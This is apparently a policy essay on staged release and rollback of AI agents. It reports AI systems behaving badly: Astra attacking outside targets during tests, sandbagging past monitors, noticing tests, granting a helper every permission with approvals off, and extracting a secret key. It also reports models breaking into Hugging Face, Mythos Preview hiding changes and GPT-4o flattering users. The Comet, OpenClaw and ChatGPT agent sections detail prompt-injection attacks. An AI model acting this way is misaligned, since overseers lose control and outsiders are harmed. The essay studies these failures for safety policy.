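A developer could apply the idea to the assistant by running it 100 times on each of 1,000 old emails in a sandbox and looking for messages it mishandles occasionally. This would take a lot of compute, since each run can involve many steps. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a way to measure small probabilities with far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail would need. The method, importance sampling, steers the model towards the harmful behaviour so that failures become common, then corrects for how much the steering raised their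 frequency.

These forecasts can't replace a staged release. Jones and colleagues assume that later requests will resemble the tested ones and that attackers won't adapt, and they checked their forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude. The forecasts are most useful for judging whether a stage with no failures was well clear of one or came close, which can't be judged from a failure count alone.

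### The Astra decision

OpenAI publicly applied a gate in August 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, bases the safeguards a model needs on what the model can do. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

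On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. According to Fortune (2026), its policy had committed it to pausing development at this threshold to allow time for safeguards. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and tests. It was right to act on suspicion, because waiting for proof would have meant waiting for a successful attack.

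It is hard to say how much effect the threshold had by itself. OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, the suspicion about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in, which did not involve Astra. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but later described its two-week training pause as following that incident.

More tests settled the question about capability. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, asked it to break in, and supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours, the model had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1, though it could have argued that the model fell short of that level because Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened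 targets in its own tests.

By then OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol, and accounts that looked risky got a stricter version of its rules. New Astra models must now pass an alignment test before OpenAI staff can use them as coding agents, and then go through a period of restricted use. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, which was 27 days after the first announcement, but initially limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

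The evidence for that last decision was more mixed. Apollo Research had three days with a nearly final version. Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it reasoned, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. UK AISI put Astra through simulated hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left open by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. UK AISI could not complete its tests of whether Astra would be hard to monitor when working as an agent.

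OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitoring had become less reliable. Astra's written reasoning revealed less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. When researchers told Astra to deliberately do badly on coding tasks and hide it, the first layer of the company's monitoring caught 2.1% of cases. Nobody has shown that Astra does this unprompted, but at that detection rate, 30,000 tasks without an alarm would be compatible with hidden underperformance in about one task in 210.

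OpenAI released the model because it judged that better behaviour outweighed weaker monitoring. It said it would not let monitoring weaken beyond a certain limit without new ways to demonstrate good behaviour, but it did not publish the limit, which makes it hard for outsiders to hold the company to it. The capability gate had a definition written years earlier, but the release gate required only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework at the time.

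### The argument over pausing

OpenAI slowed development after Hugging Face had already been breached. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) points out that the company had not caught the break-in when it happened, and its staff had seen warning signs since May. A pause in June would have taken the same two weeks and might have prevented the breach. The company's defenders can answer that nobody had linked those signs to an attack, and that OpenAI slowed Astra before that model had harmed anyone.

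Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign. She argued that pacing should mean giving a company enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. Andrew Freedman, who runs the safety non-profit Fathom, also thought the effort was genuine, but said its length and strength would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports both views.

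Anthropic, by contrast, argued in a risk report published on August 14 that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards the report described. The company had once committed to pausing if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it dropped that commitment from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February. In the new version, Anthropic argues that one developer pausing while others continued without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe", as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

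The argument is somewhat persuasive for the development of new models, where a careful company that stops may lose its influence over how the technology develops. It is much less persuasive for a gate on a product, because holding back one permission for a month gives rivals a few customers but doesn't change anyone's ability to defend against dangerous AI. The argument also depends on the safeguards working, and the same report disclosed the contractors' missing filters.

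Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* revealed that the company had paused some work after all. Following its own incidents, it had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its internal ones, and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It also called for a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate its pace. So both companies had paused the activities they could not yet monitor or contain, regardless of what they said about pauses in general. Pausing specific activities is narrower and more useful than halting a whole company, and a gate for a single privilege should work the same way.

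### Triggers and the time to recover

Rolling back access needs criteria for the same reason that widening it does. For severe failures, such as a payment nobody authorised or an attempt to switch off monitoring, one confirmed case should be enough to withdraw the privilege involved. For milder failures, the criterion should be a failure rate, and the developer has to allow for chance variation in that rate.

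If the developer tolerates one minor failure in 10,000 tasks and the preview handles 10,000 tasks a day, the developer should expect about one failure a day. Four or more will occur by chance about once every 53 days, so a trigger set at four will sometimes stop a healthy preview. That is usually acceptable, because a false alarm in a small preview inconveniences few people. At ten million tasks a day, the expected number of failures is 1,000, and chance rarely moves it by more than a hundred, so a jump to 1,200 almost certainly means something has changed.

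The harm before a rollback depends on how long the developer takes to notice the problem, decide what to do, and restore a safe state. In a system that handles ten million tasks a day, a new fault that affects one task in 10,000 would cause about 42 failures an hour. If recovery took about four days from full rollout, as it did in the GPT-4o rollback, the fault would cause about 4,000 failures.

Detection has often been the slowest part of a rollback, and when it takes months, the speed of cutting access afterward hardly matters. The earliest incident Anthropic initially reported to Congress happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. The company began its search two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would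 ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found an older case, from January.

Both companies have since built faster monitors. For Astra, software reads the model's reasoning and actions as it works and can pause or end a session that looks seriously wrong. But it runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step, so harm can happen before it reacts. It also can't automatically pause some customer API requests, because nothing links one request to the next. An agent as fast as the one that erased PocketOS's database would do its damage before most monitors of this kind reacted.

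Restoring the previous model is also not always the safest response. Sol was about three times as vulnerable as Astra to repeated prompt injection, so a developer that returned everyone to Sol because of a fault in Astra would increase that risk. Turning off a single privilege is often quicker and has fewer side effects. If the assistant starts paying the wrong suppliers, the developer can remove its payment tool in minutes and let it keep drafting replies.

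### What a rollback leaves behind

Rolling back a model doesn't undo what it has already set up. In OpenAI's simulation, a user asked Astra to create an hourly helper that would watch for failing software checks and fix them. Astra gave the helper every available permission across the user's chat, code and task systems, turned off approval for individual actions, and scheduled it to run. Rolling back Astra would have left those permissions, and possibly the schedule, in place. In another case, Astra extracted a secret access key from a running service and used it to read messages. Someone would have to cancel the key to end that access.

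A rollback plan has to list what the agent can create, including scheduled jobs, other agents, access keys, forwarding rules and shared files, and describe how staff will find and remove each one. Staff need complete logs to do this, because without them they may restore the old model and still not know what the new one left in place.

A developer can't recall a message that someone has read or force a fraudster to return a payment, but it can make some actions reversible in advance. If it holds the assistant's outgoing messages for ten minutes and keeps deleted files for 30 days, there is still time to stop or undo these actions when a monitor takes a few minutes to flag them.

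A developer cannot impose such a delay after publishing a model's weights. Suppose a developer removes material about cyberattacks from a model's training data, offers the model only through its own servers for two weeks, and then publishes the weights.

During those two weeks, the developer can still withhold the weights if outsiders find something alarming. After the release, it can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it, and people with a copy can try to train the missing skills back in.

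If a hosted system has a fault, the tasks at risk are roughly those that run before somebody notices and stops it. Once the weights are published, that number grows to include every task that anyone will ever run on any copy, and no pilot is large enough to cover that. The developer therefore has to base its decision much more on what the model can do when someone deliberately removes its safeguards, and it has to make that judgement before anyone can download the weights.

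## Do stages catch failures that open release would miss?

Staged release could reveal failures that open release never would, reveal them sooner, or limit how many people they harm before somebody notices. The evidence is strongest for limiting harm. When a developer gives everyone a powerful agent on the same day, users, researchers and criminals usually find its faults quickly, but by then many people depend on it.

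### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer or a rented server and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Depending on what the user connects, it can read and send email, edit files and run commands. Anyone could download it, with no waitlist or limited preview. Until the end of January 2026 it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot, among other names. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, quotes Steinberger calling it unfinished and warning that "most non-techies should not install this".

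Many people installed it anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that installations visible from the public internet rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week at the end of January. Cruz counted more than 30,000 between January 27 and February 8. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports over 40,000 in the first 24 hours of scanning. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) puts the count above 135,000 by February 12. The firms scanned in different ways, so these numbers don't form a single growth curve. But SecurityScorecard noted that exposure to a flaw usually shrinks after the first scan, as people apply fixes, and here it kept growing.

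Censys found that most exposed installations still required a token, which works like a password, though Cruz showed that OpenClaw would accept the single letter "a" as a token. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports that attackers could have taken control of 12,812 of the 40,214 installations in SecurityScorecard's scan. The overall share with a vulnerability is less certain, since the magazine reports 63% and SecurityScorecard itself reports 35.4%.

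Researchers found serious flaws within days of the surge. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit research organisation, describes four findings from a ten-day period. On January 25, a researcher reported hundreds of exposed control panels. The researcher used one to read the credentials of connected apps and take full control of the agent's container. The next day, others showed that a "skill", an add-on that gives the agent new instructions, could run an attacker's code on the user's computer.

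The February 1 finding was a one-click attack. If a user opened a malicious link, the web page could steal the token, connect to OpenClaw, turn off its confirmation prompts and run commands outside the sandbox. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that this worked even on installations that accepted only local connections, because the user's own browser made the connection. On February 3, the security firm HiddenLayer showed that a web page could plant lasting instructions in the agent, which would then follow commands from a remote server.

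Criminals were about as fast. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in early February the security firm Koi audited 2,857 skills in OpenClaw's marketplace and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. Of these, 335 used fake installation requirements to infect Macs with data-stealing malware. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites a separate Bitdefender analysis that found about 17% of the skills it examined were malicious.

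The code had been public for two months before the first finding on MITRE's list. Publishing it evidently wasn't enough to attract much scrutiny. Researchers and criminals both took an interest when people started using the software.

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) counted 470 security advisories (published notices of a flaw) for OpenClaw between January 31 and April 15, or about six a day. By May 15 there were 602, according to *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026). Some of this may reflect a general increase in bug hunting. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) found that GitHub's database had 10,492 reviewed advisories across all software for 2026 by late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the three previous years. OpenClaw had 629, more than any other project.

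### Which stage would have found OpenClaw's flaws

Sandboxed testing could have revealed the missing limits. MITRE found that OpenClaw needed no approval to delete files, use credentials or send data to outsiders. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the framework never enforced isolation itself, so the sandbox's strength depended on each user's container configuration. A tester could find both problems by asking the agent to perform a list of dangerous actions and recording which ones it carried out.

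Sandbox testing could also catch some failures that need no attacker. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) reconstruct one from a user's report in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*. Someone asks the agent to debug a project, and it searches the configuration files, reads the passwords stored there and may repeat those passwords in its answer. They illustrated this with dummy passwords, and a developer could test for it by planting dummy passwords in a sandbox.

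An independent red team would probably have found the one-click takeover. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) says an automated audit of the code found one flaw, which a researcher combined with another. Most of the advisories concerned fairly conventional software. About half involved the gateway, which passes messages between OpenClaw's components, or the connections to chat apps. Only 11 of the 470 involved the text the model reads. A security firm with no special knowledge of AI could have found many of the rest, though hardly all of them in a few weeks.

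The exposed control panels were a problem of user behaviour, which a limited preview is good at revealing. According to Cruz, people wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a server and set OpenClaw to accept outside connections. An error message then blocked them, but it also included the name of the setting that would turn the protection off. A preview with even a hundred ordinary users would probably have shown Steinberger that some people would turn it off.

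Malicious skills are harder to catch in a small preview, because it attracts few criminals. But a red team could have predicted the attack, as researchers demonstrated on January 26, and a release gate could have kept the marketplace closed until someone was checking submissions.

The developer of an open-source agent can't enforce a user limit on code that anyone may copy, but can still stage the agent's privileges by shipping it with the sandbox on and the riskiest tools off. Some users will change these defaults, but they will at least have chosen to. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, 2026, still did not turn on its sandbox automatically.

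### Comet

Comet, an AI browser from the search company Perplexity, went through stages, but one of its worst flaws remained afterwards. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack the browser before launch. Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four prompt injection techniques from an audit in April 2025. All the resulting attacks could send a user's Gmail messages to an attacker when the user asked Comet to summarise a web page. One page, for instance, contained a fake abuse check with instructions for the agent to copy text from a "detection page" that redirected to Gmail. Perplexity's security lead said the audit helped the company close these gaps before launch.

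Perplexity released Comet on July 9, 2025, to subscribers paying $200 a month and some people from a waitlist, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity releases Comet browser globally at no cost after three-month limited rollout*. Sixteen days later, researchers at Brave, which makes a rival browser, found that they could control Comet by hiding instructions in a Reddit comment, according to Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet looked up the user's email address, requested a login code from Perplexity, read the code in Gmail and posted the address and code in a reply to the comment. The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account.

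Perplexity had a first fix within two days, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. By August 13 the flaw appeared to be gone. Brave published its account on August 20, then found that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack. PPC Land's *Comet browser faces multiple security vulnerabilities from prompt injection* describes further flaws that other groups reported between August and October. Perplexity made the browser free to everyone on October 2.

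The red team had found the general weakness three months before launch, and the failure came afterwards. Perplexity may well have blocked the particular attacks in the audit, but that would be little evidence that it had blocked similar ones. One attack in the audit worked only because its text contained accidental spelling mistakes, and when the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the fraud. Anyone who retested with the corrected text would have concluded that the browser was safe.

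The limited release did help, since Brave reported the flaw ten weeks before the browser became free, when far fewer people were using it. It also shows that a system can attract outside researchers without being open to everyone. However, a preview like this needs conditions that the system must meet before access expands, and Perplexity expanded access after a summer in which outsiders kept finding new ways to attack the browser.

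### Where failures came to light

The table sorts known failures by the stage that found them.

| Failure | Found in or by | Missed by | Known harm outside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra gives a helper agent every available permission | Simulation before release | None reported | None |
| Claude in Chrome deletes email on a stranger's instructions | Anthropic's tests before the pilot | None reported | None |
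| Attackers can take over ChatGPT agent | Independent red team | OpenAI's engineers, who thought the flaws useless | None reported |
| Claude Mythos Preview stops colleagues' jobs and publishes their material | Monitored internal use | 24-hour review | None reported |
| OpenAI's long-running model posts results publicly against instructions | Limited internal use | Earlier tests | Minor |
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's investigation | Monitoring of sandboxed tests | Intrusion into a company's systems |
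| Claude models break into real systems during an outside partner's tests | Search of old transcripts | Monitoring during the tests | Intrusions into outside systems |
| Comet leaks private data when summarising a page | Red team, then outsiders during the limited release | Fixes made before launch | None reported |
| Claude in Chrome can expose data from connected services | Outside researchers during the beta | Pilot and earlier tests | None reported |
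| GPT-4o flatters users and urges impulsive actions | Full release | Offline tests and the small trial | Up to 500 million weekly users exposed |
| A jailbreak gets past Claude Fable 5's safeguards | General release | Red teaming | None reported |
| OpenAI's Agent Builder can create an agent that obeys an attacker | Outside researchers after release | Any tests before release | None reported |
| Replit's agent deletes a live database | A customer | Any tests before release | One customer's data, later recovered |
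| A Cursor agent deletes PocketOS's database | A customer | Any tests before release | Months of data and 30 hours of service |
| OpenClaw users expose their control panels | Outside researchers after open release | No earlier stage | Tens of thousands of installations exposed |
| One click can hand over an OpenClaw agent | Outside researchers after open release | No earlier stage | No confirmed widespread attacks |
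| OpenClaw skills install malware | Outside researchers after open release | No earlier stage | Unknown number of infected computers |

Tests, red teams or monitored internal use revealed the first five failures, with little or no harm to outsiders. The last eight emerged only after general or open release. This supports the claim that staging limits harm, but the break-ins during testing are a large exception. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents in the Hugging Face case carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

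Staged release has a mixed record of catching failures quickly. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o missed a fault that was obvious within days of full release, while monitored internal use of Mythos Preview revealed problems before general users could encounter them. Some of Anthropic's break-ins went unnoticed for months at a supposedly early stage. How quickly a failure is found seems to depend more on whether anyone checks the records than on how many people have access.

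It is harder to show that open release would have missed any of the first five failures permanently. Somebody would surely have complained about a cancelled job or a deleted inbox. Open release is most likely to miss failures that leave no obvious trace, such as Mythos Preview hiding a change from a file's history. Anthropic found those failures because it could search its own employees' sessions. An agent that runs on users' own computers may leave no central record to search. Akhond and colleagues had to rely on what people chose to report, and found that 162 of more than 25,000 Reddit posts were about concrete security concerns.

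These 17 failures are also not a representative sample. A developer that catches a fault in private can fix it without disclosing it, while OpenClaw's advisories are public. That makes staging look less effective than it is. But developers wrote most of the accounts of their own successes and decide what counts as a serious incident, which could make staging look more effective than it is. It isn't known which of these biases is larger.

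Above all, nobody has released the same agent in stages to one group and openly to another, so there is no controlled comparison. OpenClaw and Claude in Chrome differ in nearly everything, including who built them, who can read the code and whether anyone could withdraw them. A developer could run a real experiment with a modest privilege, such as permission to reschedule meetings, by giving it to some randomly chosen customer organisations all at once and to others in steps, then comparing the damage. The experiment would be hard to justify for permission to make payments. That leaves comparisons with fields that have staged their releases for longer.

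### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that used its software. About 8.5 million of them crashed, by Microsoft's estimate. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but this did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and many needed repair by hand.

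CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent small data updates for recognising new attacks to all machines at once. The faulty file was one of these updates, which a buggy automated check had approved. Afterwards, the company began staging these updates too, starting with a small group of machines, and gave customers more control over when to install them.

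Staging would have greatly reduced the harm from CrowdStrike's faulty update. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the machines that crashed, it could have stopped the release after about 85,000 failures instead of about 8.5 million. CrowdStrike would have found the fault either way, because it was obvious within minutes.

Small changes to AI systems need staged release too. A new line in an agent's standing instructions looks as harmless as CrowdStrike's data file did. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance, but concluded in its review that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch".

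In other ways, the comparison overstates how well staging would work for AI agents. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed machines immediately and visibly, so a trial on a hundred of them would have caught the fault. An agent's fault may be much rarer and harder to see. The faulty GPT-4o update passed the kind of small trial that CrowdStrike's update never had. There was also no attacker waiting for the CrowdStrike update to reach more machines, as there could be with an agent.

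### Drug trials

Medicine has been testing in stages for much longer. A new drug normally goes through three phases of human trials, starting with a few dozen people and ending with hundreds or thousands. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter these trials never reach the market, often because they don't work well enough and sometimes because they are harmful.

Many approved drugs later turn out to have safety problems. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* reports that about a third of the new drugs approved in the United States between 2001 and 2010 needed significant safety action afterwards, most often a new boxed warning, the most serious kind. *New Serious Safety Warnings for Targeted Anticancer Agents* reports that 35 of 37 cancer drugs gained at least one new warning after approval, and that the average number of warnings per drug rose from 5.1 to 8.5 over ten years.

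When drugs are tested for less time, more of their safety problems seem to emerge after approval. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* cites studies linking faster approval to more safety problems later. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports that the US regulator approved 52 new cancer drugs through its accelerated process between 2011 and 2020, and that 36 of them (69%) needed later safety action. Half of the 36 had their first action within 2.2 years. The 69% includes less serious warnings, so it can't be compared directly with the figure of one-third. Only six of the 52 drugs got a new boxed warning, and two left the market for safety reasons. Drugs for advanced cancer may also be more toxic regardless of how long the trials last.

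The rule of three explains part of this pattern. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a particular reaction, that reaction could still affect one patient in 1,000.

But drug trials also reveal harms that might never be noticed in general use. Suppose a drug raises the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 3%. Doctors would be unlikely to notice, because some of their patients have heart attacks anyway. A large trial can detect the increase because it compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't. Such comparisons are the best argument that staging can find what open release would miss, and AI developers could run more of them. If an assistant chooses slightly worse suppliers than a clerk would, no single choice looks like a failure. A pilot that compares its choices with the clerk's would reveal the difference.

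AI agents differ from drugs in ways that limit the comparison. A drug's chemistry stays the same after approval, but an agent may get a new model every few months, long before 2.2 years have passed. People also try to trick agents into causing harm, which has no equivalent with drugs. Drugs mostly harm the people who take them, and trial participants have consented, whereas an agent can harm a stranger who has never heard of it. A drug regulator can refuse approval, while most AI developers decide for themselves whether to release. However, AI developers can record every action a hosted agent takes and withdraw the agent the same day, so they don't have to wait years for a pattern to emerge.

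### The case for early, wide release

OpenAI calls its general approach iterative deployment. The company releases a series of increasingly capable systems, learns from how people use them, and gives society time to adapt to each one. The strongest argument for this approach is that developers cannot test for uses nobody has thought of or study habits people have not yet formed. For example, by the time of the GPT-4o update, many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. OpenAI says it had seen much less of this a year earlier.

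Waiting to release a system also limits what people can learn about it. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": AI systems improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Acting too early can lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for proof can leave people unprotected. Supporters of early release can add that the evidence will emerge even more slowly if hardly anyone may use the systems.

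This is a good argument for getting real users early, but a developer can do that without giving everyone access at once. If one person in a hundred would use an assistant in some unexpected way, a preview with 1,000 people will include about ten of them. Habits that take a year to form are an exception, and a developer can catch those only by continuing to watch after general availability. A developer can also widen access faster than privileges. OpenAI could learn what millions of people want from an assistant while the assistant still asks permission before sending anything.

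OpenClaw is the best example of what many outside testers can do. They reported six flaws a day for eleven weeks, and no developer is likely to hire a red team that does the same. The maintainers fixed the one-click flaw before depthfirst published it, and had closed 137 of the 180 concrete security issues that Akhond and colleagues examined. Other products can benefit too. *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations when it released its own browser, ChatGPT Atlas. A closed preview with a strict confidentiality agreement would have prevented most of these benefits.

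Outside testers need access, but they can have it without a hundred thousand other people relying on the product. OpenClaw was scrutinized while its users' real passwords were at risk. In the 2025 red-teaming competition, a large crowd put agents under the same scrutiny using simulated tools, so nobody lost any data. An open-source developer can do something similar by publishing the code, inviting attacks on a test installation, and leaving the marketplace and remote access for a later version.

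Supporters of wide release also argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers, and need them first. OpenAI objected to the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 partly for this reason. It judged the model better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, which would mean wide access favours defence. That judgement now looks more doubtful, since GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the Hugging Face intrusion within weeks, though with its production safeguards off.

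Still, defenders lose something when they have to wait for access, and small ones usually wait longest. The best response is to vet more applicants, faster, and to separate the abilities defenders need from privileges they don't. A small hospital, for instance, needs help finding and fixing vulnerabilities in its systems. A model that reads code and proposes fixes can provide that help long before anyone lets an agent answer the hospital's email or pay its suppliers unattended.
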